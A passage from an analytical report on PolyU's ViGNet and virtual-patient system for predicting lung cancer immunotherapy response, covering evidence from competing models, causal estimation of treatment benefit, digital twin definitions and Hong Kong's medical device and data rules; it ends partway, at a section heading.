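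Supporters of gene data can reply that slides may not contain enough information. In the French study, slides alone predicted death within a year barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56 depending on the method, while gene expression reached 0.75. For predicting either death within a year or progression within six months, every method that improved on the best single kind of data included gene expression in its best combination. The gene profiles also suggested a biological explanation, as patients tended to live longer if their tumours contained many dendritic cells, which show fragments of the tumour to T cells.

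But the French team reduced each slide to 134 measurements chosen in advance, such as the density of inflammatory cells. A network that learns its own features might find more, and Deep-IO's AUC of 0.66 at new hospitals shows that a slide carries some information about response. But Deep-IO's scores had no significant link with survival in the 77 European patients with squamous cell carcinoma. Among 75 patients without PD-L1, its AUC was 0.53, while a simple count of immune cells on the same slides reached 0.77. These groups are small, but the second result suggests that a more complex model isn't always better at predicting response from a slide.

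As a compromise, Captier and colleagues suggest using gene expression in research to find out what matters, then measuring that with a cheaper method. HistoTME follows a similar idea.

On present evidence, a hospital would do better to start with a slide model combined with PD-L1, which needs no new test and has at least been tried in several countries. Gene expression is promising enough to study further, but the evidence for its advantage comes largely from 80 patients at one hospital. A model that requires it should clearly outperform the slide model combined with PD-L1 before hospitals give patients another test.

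### Where ViGNet stands

Unlike most of these models, ViGNet combines slides with gene expression and adds the cancer type as text. LIRA, which JNCCN 360 attributes to Zhaojun Wang of Nanfang Hospital in Guangdong and colleagues, also uses slides and gene expression. Captier and colleagues also had both, but averaged the predictions of simple models built on hand-picked features. ViGNet's encoders probably learn their own features at several scales, which could reveal patterns nobody had thought to measure, but they would need data from more patients to do so reliably.

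If the 82.55% is an AUC, it is 2.5 points above DyAM's and well inside DyAM's confidence interval. It would also exceed 0.8, which Deep-IO's developers call ideal and their own model did not reach. But a model that uses only CT scans and clinical data has reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89 for predicting durable benefit. ViGNet's score is good for this field but not exceptional, and it does not show that slides and gene expression are the best data to combine.

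If ViGNet's figure is accuracy, the closest comparison is Deep-IO's 71% in Europe. ViGNet would look much better by that comparison, but only if a similar share of patients responded to immunotherapy in both groups.

Running several models on the same patients would settle which predicts response best. Vanguri and colleagues released their data and code, but ViGNet could not run on their patients because the records included DNA mutations but not gene expression. The French patients with both slides and gene profiles would be a better match. Most of them also received chemotherapy, so a fair test would have to report results separately for those on pembrolizumab alone, who made up only 25 of the 80 patients with complete data.

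## From predicting response to simulating treatments

PolyU says its system can "simulate the effectiveness of different treatment options". For a patient with advanced lung cancer, that would mean estimating how they would do on immunotherapy, on chemotherapy and on both together. ViGNet and most competing models cover only immunotherapy.

### Response and benefit

Statisticians write the quantity that a treatment simulator needs as E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*]. Here *a* is a treatment, *Y*(*a*) is the outcome the patient would have on that treatment, and *X* is what doctors know about the patient beforehand. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all patients with the same *X*. The treatment benefit is the difference between two of these estimates:

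benefit = E[*Y*(immunotherapy) | *X*] − E[*Y*(chemotherapy) | *X*]

The table shows three invented patients, with response as the outcome.

| Patient | Chance of response on immunotherapy | Chance of response on chemotherapy | Benefit of immunotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| B | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| C | 40% | 50% | −10 points |

A model that perfectly predicted response to immunotherapy would rank A first and B last. But B gains the most from the drug, and C would do better on chemotherapy.

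Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients like A and 100 like B, but can afford only 100 courses of immunotherapy and gives everyone else chemotherapy. If it follows the response model and gives immunotherapy to the A patients, 60 of them respond, along with 5 of the B patients, for a total of 65. If it gives immunotherapy to the B patients instead, 30 of them respond, along with 55 of the A patients, for a total of 85. Even a hospital with no budget limit could do harm by reserving immunotherapy for patients with at least a 50% chance of responding to it, because patients like B would get chemotherapy and their chance of response would fall from 30% to 5%.

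Response is also only one possible choice of *Y*. Responses to checkpoint inhibitors often last longer than responses to chemotherapy, so A's gain in survival could be larger than 5 points suggests. Side effects could make it smaller. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests scoring each strategy as its benefit minus its toxicity and its burden on the patient, with the weights fixed before the analysis.

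As *KEAP1* mutations showed, identifying the sickest patients does not identify those a drug will help. Randomised trials provide broader evidence. *Heterogeneous treatment effect of immune checkpoint inhibitors by pretreatment prognosis* used machine learning to score patients' outlook before treatment and tested whether the benefit of a checkpoint inhibitor varied with that score. According to Zhao and colleagues, the analysis covered 10 trials of atezolizumab, and most of the trials supporting the drug's approved uses showed no stable link between outlook and benefit.

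### Why past records can give the wrong answer

Comparing earlier patients who received different treatments can give a misleading estimate of benefit, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome, a problem called confounding.

For example, a doctor may add chemotherapy to immunotherapy when a tumour is large and needs urgent treatment. Suppose that adding it raises every patient's chance of response by 10 percentage points, and that doctors add it for 80 of 100 patients with large tumours but 20 of 100 with small ones.

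| | Immunotherapy alone | Immunotherapy with chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Small tumours | 40 of 80 respond (50%) | 12 of 20 respond (60%) |
| Large tumours | 4 of 20 respond (20%) | 24 of 80 respond (30%) |
| **All patients** | **44 of 100 respond (44%)** | **36 of 100 respond (36%)** |

The combination is better for both kinds of tumour but looks 8 points worse overall because most patients who received it had large tumours. A neural network trained on these records without tumour size could predict that chemotherapy does harm. Adding more patients would not correct this error and would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

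If the records include tumour size, researchers can correct the error by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their tumour size. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability of receiving the treatment they got. Patients with small tumours had a 20% chance of receiving the combination, so the 12 who responded to it count five times each, or 60 in total. The 24 responders with large tumours count 1.25 times each, or 30 in total. The weighted response rate is therefore 90 out of 200, or 45%. The same calculation gives 35% for immunotherapy alone, which recovers the true difference of 10 points.

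This only works for reasons that are in the patient's record. If the doctor chose a gentler treatment because the patient looked frail but didn't record that, weighting cannot remove the bias. The method also needs some patients of each kind on each treatment. In the study from the Institut Curie, every patient whose tumour tested negative for PD-L1 received chemotherapy as well as pembrolizumab, so those records cannot show how such patients would have done on pembrolizumab alone.

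### Randomised trials and causal methods

A randomised trial avoids confounding because chance decides who gets which treatment. Frail patients and large tumours are split roughly equally between the groups, even when nobody recorded frailty or tumour size. Researchers can train a model on both groups to estimate the outcome under each treatment.

I-SABR-SELECT, which Zhao and colleagues consider a representative example, did this for early-stage NSCLC that surgeons could not remove. It used data from a trial that randomly assigned patients to precisely targeted radiotherapy with or without immunotherapy. The model used clinical data and scan measurements to estimate how much each patient would gain from the added immunotherapy. The gain was larger among patients for whom it recommended the combination. The team also tested the model on a separate group of patients.

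Trials are usually too small to measure differences in benefit between patients. Suppose researchers split a trial in half, with high PD-L1 patients in one group and low PD-L1 patients in the other. With half the patients, each group's estimate of the benefit has twice the variance (a measure of random error). Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Measuring the difference in benefit as precisely as the trial measures the average benefit would therefore take four times as many patients. A model that estimates dozens of such differences needs far more patients.

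Trials also may not have compared the treatments a doctor is choosing between. Li and colleagues (2024) point out that trials of immunotherapy with chemotherapy as a first treatment typically compared the combination with chemotherapy alone. Those trials showed that adding immunotherapy to chemotherapy helps, but not which patients need chemotherapy added to immunotherapy.

When no suitable trial exists, researchers can design one on paper and imitate it with hospital records, a method epidemiologists call target trial emulation. They specify who would be eligible, which treatments the trial would compare, when follow-up would start and what it would measure, and only then select the patients. This prevents some common mistakes, such as leaving out patients who drop out early. Suppose 100 patients start a drug, 20 die or stop taking it before their first follow-up scan, and 25 respond. The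 response rate is 25%, but a study that includes only patients who had that scan would report 25 of 80, or 31%. A model trained on that study would overestimate how well the drug works.

Even a well-designed emulation can't correct for reasons that are missing from the records. It is the best option for many questions that nobody will ever run a trial on, but its answers are less reliable than those of a good randomised trial.

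### Is PolyU's system a digital twin?

Companies use the term "digital twin" loosely, and a digital twin can't necessarily simulate treatments. The most widely used strict definition is in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. It defines a twin as a set of virtual constructs that "mimics the structure, context, and behavior" of a real system. The twin must also update dynamically with data from its real counterpart, be able to predict, and inform valuable decisions. Two-way interaction is central to this definition, with patient data changing the model and the model's results changing the patient's care.

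| Element | What PolyU describes | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Model of an individual | Software that combines one patient's genomic data, images and records | Whether it models how the tumour behaves or only stores data and calculates scores |
| Updating from new data | New results and daily symptoms enter the system | Which predictions change as a result |
| Prediction | Estimates of how well different treatments would work | The method behind any estimate other than ViGNet's |
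| Two-way link to decisions | Predictions and alerts for doctors | Whether the chosen treatment and its result go back into the model |

PolyU's description mentions every element of the definition, so the system may well meet it. The published evidence covers only part of the third element, prediction. A shared patient file with ViGNet attached would not meet the definition, because ViGNet's prediction does not change between biopsies.

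A much simpler cancer twin had a two-way link, in which the model affected treatment and those results affected the model. NUS Medicine's *right patient right dose right time* describes a project at the National University of Singapore that tracked two blood markers, CEA and CA125, in 10 patients with advanced solid tumours. The team measured how each patient's markers changed at different drug doses and used the results to recommend the next dose. Doctors accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses, and some patients received about 20% less of the drug on average. Ten patients are too few to show whether anyone lived longer.

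A digital twin can meet the definition and still be inaccurate. For example, a model could update every hour and inform every decision, yet overestimate the benefit of the same drug each time.

### Updating a prediction

Bayes' rule is a simple way to update a prediction. It needs the current probability and the test's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the result occurs in responders than in non-responders.

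Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of responding, and a new test gives a result that occurs in 80% of responders and 20% of non-responders, for a likelihood ratio of 4. The calculation uses odds:

1. Odds before the test: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43
2. Odds after the test: 0.43 × 4 = 1.71
3. Probability after the test: 1.71 ÷ (1 + 1.71) = 63%

Among 100 such patients, 24 of the 30 responders get this result, and so do 14 of the 70 non-responders. Of those 38 patients, 24 (63%) respond. With the opposite result, the patient's chance of responding would have dropped to about 10%.

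A scientist from a company that makes cancer twins told Clinical Leader (2026) that if breast cancer returns, for example, results from a new biopsy or a blood test for tumour DNA can go into the model, which then makes new predictions about treatment.

Frequent updates can make predictions far too confident if the software treats related observations as independent. If a good appetite has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, one good day raises the estimated chance of response from 30% to 39%. If the patient logs a good appetite every day for a week and the software multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time, the estimate climbs to 88%, even though seven entries about the same appetite contain little more information than one. A system that collects symptoms daily, as PolyU's does, needs a model of how those symptoms depend on each other.

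An update can also raise the chance of response without making the treatment a much better choice. Suppose the patient with a 30% chance on immunotherapy has a 20% chance on chemotherapy, so the benefit of immunotherapy is 10 points. If the new test is relevant only to immunotherapy, the chances become 63% and 20%, and the benefit grows to 43 points. If the test instead detects something that helps with both treatments, such as good general health, and has a likelihood ratio of 4 for each, the chances become 63% and 50%, and the benefit is only 13 points. A twin that updated only its immunotherapy prediction would show a 43-point benefit in both cases.

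The most informative results often arrive too late to help choose the first treatment. *Early prediction of clinical response to checkpoint inhibitor therapy* (2021) describes a model based mainly on how fast a tumour grows, how far immune cells have entered it and how much the drug strengthens their attack. The model classified response correctly in 81.4% of patients within two months of starting treatment, using only measurements of tumour volume. A newer system, Serial CTRS, predicts survival from repeated CT scans of NSCLC patients on checkpoint inhibitors. Its developers told AJMC (2026) that it could show earlier whether a treatment is working.

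These models could help a doctor decide whether to continue a drug. This is a different decision from whether to start it, and requires comparing continuing with switching in patients who have reached the same point. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating early shrinkage or side effects as information doctors had before treatment, because both are partly caused by the treatment.

### Equations of tumour and immune cells

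One way to build a treatment simulator is to write equations for how a tumour grows and what kills it. A minimal version might be:

daily change in tumour size = growth − killing by T cells − killing by chemotherapy

Suppose a tumour would grow by 2% a day without T cells, but T cells kill 1.5% of it each day. Its net growth is 0.5% a day, so it doubles in about 140 days. If a checkpoint inhibitor doubles the killing to 3%, the tumour shrinks by 1% a day and halves in about 70 days. The software can run the equation with and without the drug from the same starting point, which gives an outcome for each option.

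The hard part is finding the right numbers for a particular patient. If the drug raised killing only to 1.9%, the tumour would keep growing, so a fairly small error in a quantity nobody can measure directly can reverse the prediction.

In 2024, a team at the University of Hong Kong (a separate institution from PolyU) published a much more detailed version in *Optimized patient-specific immune checkpoint inhibitor therapies for cancer treatment*. The team used patients' genomic and gene expression data to build equations that describe how tumour cells, immune cells, chemotherapy and checkpoint inhibitors affect one another. They then used reinforcement learning to train software to find the best doses. The software tries many schedules on simulated patients and gradually learns which ones work.

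The software learned to recommend different schedules depending on how many T cells the tumour contained:

- With almost no T cells, it recommended high-dose chemotherapy alone.
- With few T cells, it recommended a medium dose of chemotherapy to draw more of them in, followed by the checkpoint inhibitor.
- With many T cells, it recommended both drugs at the same time.

The advice fits how checkpoint inhibitors work, but in several simulated tumours with few T cells, resistant cells grew so quickly that the combination eventually failed.

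The team reported that the equations could predict real patients' response to checkpoint inhibitors and that the learned schedules outperformed fixed ones. The schedules were compared in numerical experiments that used the same equations the software trained on. If those equations overestimate how many T cells chemotherapy draws in, the software will learn to rely on that effect and will score well for doing so. *Revolutionizing Cancer Treatment with AI and Mathematical Modeling*, a summary by HKU's data science institute, says the team is working with oncologists to validate the model in clinical settings.

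Later work has had the same limitation. *Personalizing Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Regimens for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (Christenson, Wu, Hormuth and colleagues, 2025) used a twin based on MRI scans to calculate personal chemotherapy schedules for 50 patients. One set of schedules reduced the final number of tumour cells by a median of 17.6% compared with standard treatment, and another controlled the tumour equally well with 12.6% less of the drugs. These reductions were also calculated rather than observed in patients. *Multiscale mathematical model-informed reinforcement learning optimizes combination treatment scheduling in glioblastoma evolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to schedule treatment for a simulated brain cancer. An August 2026 review, *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, still describes reinforcement learning as less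 mature in oncology than ordinary prediction, with its clinical use dependent on reliable simulators.

### Logical models of a tumour's genes

Another kind of simulator replaces rates with rules about which genes and proteins switch others on or off. For example, cells constantly repair damage to their DNA, and the drug olaparib blocks one of the ways they do it. A toy model might have a single rule, that a cell survives if repair route 1 or repair route 2 works. Olaparib switches off route 1. A healthy cell survives on route 2, but a tumour cell dies if a mutation has already disabled route 2. To simulate a patient, the software sets the switches to match the tumour's mutations, applies a drug and follows the rules until the result stops changing.

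Researchers at University College London (UCL) and Cambridge built a far larger model of this type for triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form that lacks the usual drug targets. Victori and colleagues published it in *Cell Reports Medicine* in October 2026. Healthcare Today's *UCL researchers develop tool for aggressive blood cancers* (2026), whose headline names the wrong disease, describes how the team tested the model. They built twins of 31 patients from PARTNER, a trial that randomly assigned patients to chemotherapy with or without olaparib, and simulated both treatments and no treatment on every twin. In 74% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether treatment would work.

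The model predicted the response correctly for 23 of 31 patients (74%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. Thirteen patients did not respond fully. If the other 18 did, predicting a full response for everyone would have been right 58% of the time, which is just inside the interval. The result is encouraging, but the test is too small to show that the model does much better than this simple guess.

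The twins also suggested at least one extra targeted drug for 12 of the 13 patients without a full response. For 10 of them, the model predicted that the drug would leave no detectable invasive cancer in the breast and lymph nodes. Medical Insider's *Цифровой двойник опухоли предсказал ответ на лечение* (2026) notes that none of the patients received these drugs as part of the test. The 74% therefore applies only to treatments the patients had, and the suggestions may not be right as often. The study's lead author, Jasmin Fisher, expects doctors to reject some of them, for example because a drug is too toxic.

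With this approach, a doctor can trace which rules led to a suggestion, which is impossible with most neural networks. But the rules come from what biologists already know, so the model can't reveal an interaction that nobody has described. A drug may also fail for reasons outside the cancer cell, such as a lack of T cells, though this matters less for olaparib than for immunotherapy.

### Statistical models of benefit

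A third approach uses data from patients who received different treatments to estimate the difference in outcomes, without modeling the biology. In the simplest version, researchers train one model on patients who received immunotherapy alone and another on patients who also received chemotherapy, then run both for a new patient. If the predicted risk of progression within three months is 35% on immunotherapy alone and 20% on the combination, the estimated benefit of adding chemotherapy is 15 percentage points.

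A-STEP, a more elaborate model, addresses this choice in metastatic NSCLC. MD Anderson's *Machine learning model improves treatment selection in non-small cell lung cancer* (2025) explains that immunotherapy alone has fewer side effects and works for many patients, but that when it fails, patients lose time in which the tumour can grow.

*Machine-learning driven strategies for adapting immunotherapy in metastatic NSCLC* (Saad, Al-Tashi and colleagues, 2025) used records from 2,300 patients in four groups, with 28 genomic and 6 clinical features. Its method, A-STEP, combines five ways of scoring the benefit of chemotherapy. A-STEP recommended a change of treatment for more than half of the patients, usually to a combination of immunotherapy and chemotherapy.

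The team then ran a simulation on an outside group and found that patients did better when their actual treatment matched the recommendation. The rate of progression or death over two years was 40% lower among those on immunotherapy alone and 42% lower among those on the combination.

For both treatments, patients did better when A-STEP had recommended the treatment they received. This suggests that A-STEP did not simply learn to identify healthier patients and recommend immunotherapy alone for them. If it had, those patients should have done better on the combination too.

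Confounding could still produce this pattern. Some patients receive immunotherapy alone, against A-STEP's recommendation, because they are too frail for chemotherapy. Others receive the combination against its recommendation because their doctor sees that the cancer is growing fast. Both groups would do badly whatever they received, which would make A-STEP's advice look better than it was. The 34 features may not capture frailty or speed of growth well enough to rule this out.

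The choice of outcome may also favour chemotherapy. The study measured A-STEP's improvement over simpler models by the risk of progression within three months, and chemotherapy's main strength is preventing early progression. Its advantage may shrink over longer periods. Li and colleagues note that in patients with non-squamous tumours and PD-L1 scores of at least 50%, immunotherapy alone and the combination had similar survival advantages over chemotherapy. A model optimised for two-year survival might recommend the combination less often.

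Random assignment would remove the confounding, as in a recent test of another company's digital twins. Cambridge Enterprise's *Independent test shows Concr's 'digital twins' predict whether chemotherapy will control* (2026) describes FarrSight, a platform that builds a twin from a patient's genomic and clinical data. Cambridge Enterprise's venture arm has invested in Concr, which makes FarrSight. Without seeing the outcomes, Concr predicted how patients would do in PASS-01, a trial that randomly assigned people with metastatic pancreatic cancer to one of two standard types of chemotherapy. Researchers in Toronto scored the predictions.

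The AUC for disease control was 0.74 in the 115 patients who could be assessed. More importantly, some patients had by chance received the treatment that FarrSight favoured for them, and their risk of death was 26% lower than the others'. No doctor had chosen the treatment, so frailty could not have determined who was in which group. But the uncertainty is large. Even if all 115 patients had died, which would give the most precise estimate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% lower to 7% higher.

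A fair test should also compare the platform's recommendations with giving every patient the treatment that works better on average. If the platform favoured the same treatment for nearly everyone, and that treatment happened to be better in this trial, its recommendations would look successful without being tailored to individual patients.

*TwinWeaver* takes another approach, rewriting a patient's history as plain text so that a large language model can forecast blood results and events such as progression. This works well with messy records, but the model learns from outcomes under doctors' past treatment choices, so researchers must still account for confounding before using it to compare treatments.

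### How does PolyU's system compare treatments?

PolyU does not name the treatments its system compares or the outcome it predicts for each. It also does not describe the method or report any test of whether patients do better on the options the system favours. The system could contain equations, rules, a statistical model or several single-treatment predictors, and each would need quite different evidence to support it. Chan's earlier "synergistic markers" method is designed to reduce confounding but does not estimate a treatment's effect.

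ViGNet alone could not compare immunotherapy with chemotherapy, because it predicts response only to immunotherapy. For patients A, B and C, it could at best fill in the first column of the table, and only if its scores were well calibrated and its training patients were similar to those now choosing a treatment.

The team could pair ViGNet with a second model, trained on patients who received chemotherapy, and subtract one prediction from the other. The two models would have to define response in the same way. They would also need to be very accurate, because the difference would carry the errors of both predictions. If each prediction had an independent standard error of 10 points, the difference would have a standard error of about 14 points, and A's 5-point benefit would be impossible to distinguish from zero. The team would also need slides and gene expression profiles from enough patients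 on chemotherapy, and a way to correct for the reasons those patients had not received immunotherapy.

LIRA, a model with similar inputs, is already a step in this direction. Its developers accounted for interactions with treatment when selecting genes. JNCCN 360 reports that patients with low LIRA scores were more likely to progress early on immunotherapy alone than on chemotherapy. Such a result can inform a choice between treatments because it concerns similar patients on both.

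PolyU's team may not need a new trial to look for the same pattern. Several completed trials randomly assigned NSCLC patients to a checkpoint inhibitor or chemotherapy, and some collected tumour tissue. If the slides and gene profiles were available, the team could score every patient with ViGNet and check whether immunotherapy had a larger advantage among patients with high scores. If high scorers did better by the same margin on both treatments, the score would reflect how ill patients were and would not help doctors choose between the treatments.

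## What stands between the system and routine care

PolyU's system has start-up funding and has drawn some attention at trade fairs, but PolyU has not named a hospital that uses it. Hong Kong has no law specifically for medical devices, so the system could reach some clinics without much proof that it works. Getting it into routine use in public hospitals would be harder, and showing that it benefits patients would be the hardest step.

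### Funding, awards and the company

The project's money has come from two PolyU schemes, the Micro Fund and Seed Fund, and from the GBA Innovation and Entrepreneurship Incubation Programme. (The GBA, or Greater Bay Area, consists of Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities in Guangdong province.) The Hong Kong Science and Technology Park has also accepted the project into its incubation programme, on conditions that PolyU does not describe. Such support helps a team turn research into a product and is typical of an early stage, before a company has many customers or large clinical studies.

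The system was also a finalist for the connected health and wellbeing prize at the 2026 Global Mobile Awards. MWC Barcelona's *2026 Categories and Awards* (2026) lists the winner as a "Ubiquitous AI Health Assistant" from China Mobile, Huawei and Ant Group. Microwave Journal reports that more than 250 independent experts judge the awards. The health prize is in the "Digital Everything" group, which honours leading digital services and also covers financial technology and private networks. The organisers' description of that group does not mention clinical evidence. Being a finalist suggests that the judges liked the idea or the technology, but it is weak evidence that the predictions are right.

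Chan is also a director of his start-up, Advantage Data Vision, which has a similar cloud platform. When the company exhibited at London Tech Week in June 2025, PolyU said that the platform used patented algorithms and "massive" datasets and "accurately predicts" response to immunotherapy, but did not give an accuracy figure or the size of the datasets. PolyU has not announced who will sell the virtual patient system. Advantage Data Vision is the obvious candidate because it is registered as a manufacturer and service provider in its entry for the Shanghai import fair, CIIE, where it offers doctors "simulated cases and predictions".

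If the company sells the system, Chan would have a financial interest in the results of his team's tests. That is a good reason to have someone outside the team score them, although such interests are common among university inventors and don't make the results wrong. Concr, the company behind the pancreatic cancer twins, had researchers in Toronto score its predictions.

PolyU writes of the system being "steadily deployed in clinical settings", which could mean one clinic trying the app, daily use in several hospitals, or only a plan. PolyU names no hospital or trial and gives no number of patients. A registered trial would be the most useful of these to know about, because researchers normally register their main outcome before they have results and can't easily swap it for a more flattering one afterwards.

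### Listing as a medical device

In January 2026, a legislator told the government that some Hong Kong doctors had similar concerns about other products, finding too little independent clinical research behind new devices from local start-ups and university teams. The Secretary for Health replied, in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ16*, that innovative devices must undergo scientific validation, including clinical trials, but confirmed that the city has no specific law on medical devices. More general laws, such as those on consumer safety and trade descriptions, apply to some products, and another law restricts medical advertising to the public.

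The Department of Health has instead run a voluntary list of devices since 2004. Manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to list their devices, because the government has a policy of buying listed devices for public healthcare, including for the Hospital Authority, which runs the public hospitals (Lam, Wong and colleagues, 2025, *Shaping a world-class medical device regulatory regime in Hong Kong, China*). The list grew from about 8,300 devices in October 2025 to more than 11,000 in December 2026. Private clinics might still buy an unlisted system, but it would struggle to reach most of the city's cancer patients.

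The department puts general devices into four classes, from Class I (lowest risk) to Class IV, and only those in Class II and above can be listed. The class depends on how invasive a device is, how long it touches the body and how much harm a malfunction could do. Software doesn't touch the body, so the potential for harm matters most. Tests on samples taken from the body have a separate scale from A to D, and those in Class B and above are eligible. ViGNet analyses tumour tissue, so it could fall under that scale, while the software that raises alerts based on symptoms might count as a general device.

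PolyU has not published a risk class for either part of the system. A low class would be hard to justify for software that could lead a doctor to withhold an effective cancer drug. For comparison, European Union rules put software that informs treatment decisions in at least the second-lowest class, and in the highest class if a wrong decision could cause death.

To list a device, a manufacturer can have a recognised outside body assess it or rely on marketing approval from one of eight reference jurisdictions. A faster channel for innovative products had sped up the listing of more than 110 devices by December 2026, according to the Hong Kong government's news service. Cisema, a regulatory consultancy, says a device qualifies for this channel if it meets one of four criteria. One criterion covers AI devices that received market authorisation within the past five years. PolyU mentions no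 such authorisation, but it could apply under another criterion, for technology with no equivalent on the market.

### What the Department of Health asks of AI

The Hong Kong Department of Health's main guidance on AI medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices (AI-MD)* (2024), requires manufacturers to keep certain records and show them to officials on request. Many of these records would answer questions that PolyU's announcement leaves open.

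| Required record | What it would reveal about PolyU's system |
|---|---|
| Source and size of the training, validation and test data | How many patients are behind the 82.55%, and which hospitals treated them |
| Method of cleaning data and filling gaps | What happens when a patient has no gene expression profile |
| Test reports for each performance claim | Whether 82.55% is an AUC or an accuracy |
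| Recommended workflow | Who sees a prediction or an alert, and what they should do next |
| Software version and retraining schedule | Whether the model changes over time, and how often |

The guidance does not require manufacturers to publish these records, so a hospital would have to ask for them. Buying the system without them would be unwise.

Once a device is listed, its manufacturer must report important changes. One of the department's examples is adding oxygen readings to a device that already uses CT images and heart signals. By the same logic, PolyU's team would have to report adding CT scans or symptoms to ViGNet's inputs. The team would also have to report removing a doctor's review of the results.

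The rules are stricter for a model that keeps learning during use, which PolyU's "continuously updated" twin may or may not do. The manufacturer must describe how the model learns and have a way to detect and deal with strange results, for example by returning to an earlier version. It must also select new data by the same criteria as the original training data. If ViGNet's developers trained it on patients at research hospitals who had complete gene profiles, it could not start learning from everybody who downloads the app. A fixed model that the team retrains and tests once a year would be easier to check.

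Manufacturers also have to watch for "concept drift", a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. For example, if doctors started adding a new drug to pembrolizumab, tumours that would have resisted pembrolizumab alone might respond. ViGNet's predictions for such tumours would then be too pessimistic, even though the software had not changed.

The guidance calls for evidence that a device performs as claimed, such as its sensitivity and specificity, and that its output has a valid link to the patient's condition. It does not call for evidence that patients live longer when doctors use the device. A system could therefore join the list because its predictions are accurate, even if they do not improve any patient's treatment.

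### A stricter system is on its way

The voluntary arrangement is unlikely to last. On 13 November 2026, the government published a bill to establish in law a new regulator, the Hong Kong Centre for Medical Products Regulation, and to combine the powers over Chinese and Western medicines under the Director of Health. Powers over devices will follow once a device law exists, according to the government's news service. The centre opened on 7 December under the Department of Health and aims to be an internationally trusted regulator by 2030.

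PolyU's system could therefore join the list under voluntary rules and later have to meet compulsory ones. Chan, Yip and Chiu (2026) argue in *A collaborative academic vision for Hong Kong’s medical device regulatory transformation* that a stronger regulatory system would build public trust and help local inventors. Jason Chan is a surgeon at another university. Two of the three have ties to device companies, so they are arguing for tighter controls on their own industry, though they also expect those controls to make the industry more credible.

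Use in a Hong Kong public hospital could also open a route to mainland China. Under a 2021 measure, designated hospitals in the Greater Bay Area can use devices already used in Hong Kong's public hospitals if the need is urgent and the Guangdong authorities agree. By October 2025, 45 institutions had obtained 73 devices this way. It may be difficult to argue that prediction software is urgently needed, at least until it has been shown to change outcomes.

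### Consent and data transfer

Data protection is already compulsory under Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. The ordinance has no stricter category for health data, so the same six principles cover a patient's gene profile and home address. An organisation may collect only the data it needs, must tell people what the data are for, and must take practical steps to keep them accurate and secure. Using data for a new purpose requires the person's express and voluntary consent.

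Using symptoms that a patient logged for an oncologist to develop drugs could count as a new purpose under the ordinance. PolyU could avoid this by listing drug development as a purpose when patients sign up. But if patients had to accept every purpose to get the app, a sick person would have little choice, so separate consent for research would be fairer. The ordinance also exempts research whose results identify nobody. This exemption would apply much more clearly to a study of response rates than to the sale of individual records.

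A section of the ordinance would restrict transfers of personal data out of Hong Kong, but the government had not brought that section into force by 2025, 30 years after the ordinance passed. The other principles still apply to organisations that send data abroad. In 2023, the Hong Kong and mainland authorities introduced a voluntary standard contract for transfers within the Greater Bay Area. The contract bars recipients from passing data outside the area, so a hospital in Shenzhen could receive a patient's record but could not forward it to a drug company in Beijing. Use of mainland patients' data must also comply with mainland law, which treats medical information as sensitive and generally requires separate consent.

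### Testing on patients elsewhere

Other teams have found it hard to get similar tools into clinics. In September 2025, Provenzano, Favali and colleagues reported in *Integrating radiomics and real-world data to predict immune checkpoint inhibitor efficacy* that no AI tool for predicting immunotherapy outcomes in NSCLC from scans had been approved for clinical use. They attributed this mainly to small samples and poor performance on new patients. Their statement is now more than a year old and does not cover models such as ViGNet that use slides or gene expression.

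The sample in the team's own study, which combined scans with health records, shrank from 664 patients to 375. To predict two-year survival, the team excluded patients with too little follow-up and then balanced the numbers of survivors and non-survivors, which left 204. Most of these were used for training, so the final test had just 41 patients. The model reached an AUC of 0.79, but its advantage over PD-L1 was not statistically significant.

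In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a related kind of tool, ArteraAI Prostate, which uses biopsy slides to estimate the long-term outlook of men with prostate cancer. Its developers had slides and many years of follow-up from large randomised trials, a much better source of data than one hospital's records.

ViGNet's first test should be external validation, because it is relatively cheap and cannot harm anyone. The team could use stored data, and would fix the model and its cut-off beforehand. If ViGNet did no better than PD-L1 at new hospitals, the later, more expensive tests would be pointless.

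Suitable data are scarce, though, and collecting them takes years. *APOLLO11* (Prelaj, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian network that gathers records, scans, slides and biological samples from lung cancer patients on newer drugs. The network screened 52 cancer centres and recruited 32. By February 2025, 20 had ethical approval, seven had started enrolling patients and four had begun collecting biological samples.

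Those seven centres had contributed 2,020 patients, of whom 1,732 had NSCLC. Only 221 joined prospectively, meaning that researchers enrolled them and then followed them. The other 1,799 came from past records. Fewer patients had the more demanding types of data, with 735 in the imaging group, 264 with a profile of the immune cells in their blood, and 42 with gene activity measured cell by cell.

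The network has some features that PolyU could copy:

- A shared dictionary of medical terms replaces free text, so that every hospital records the same thing in the same way.
- Hospitals that can't store biological samples can still contribute records and images.
- Patients give consent once for all research on newer lung cancer drugs, and have to be asked again for anything else.
- A finished model must face a final test on patients from a centre that did not help to train it.

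APOLLO11 also plans to use federated learning, which avoids sending patients' records and images to a central database. The network intends to start with three hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes in the model's numbers to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns an improved model, and the process repeats. Federated learning could suit PolyU if it wants to learn from patients on both sides of the border, but the changes each hospital sends also need protection because they can sometimes reveal information about its patients.

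Prelaj and colleagues seem too optimistic in suggesting that a model which passes their final test is potentially ready for clinical use. Deep-IO's AUC varied between the three European hospitals, so a test at one outside centre could make a model look better or worse than it is. Even a good result at ten centres would not show that doctors make better decisions with the model than without it.

### Running silently

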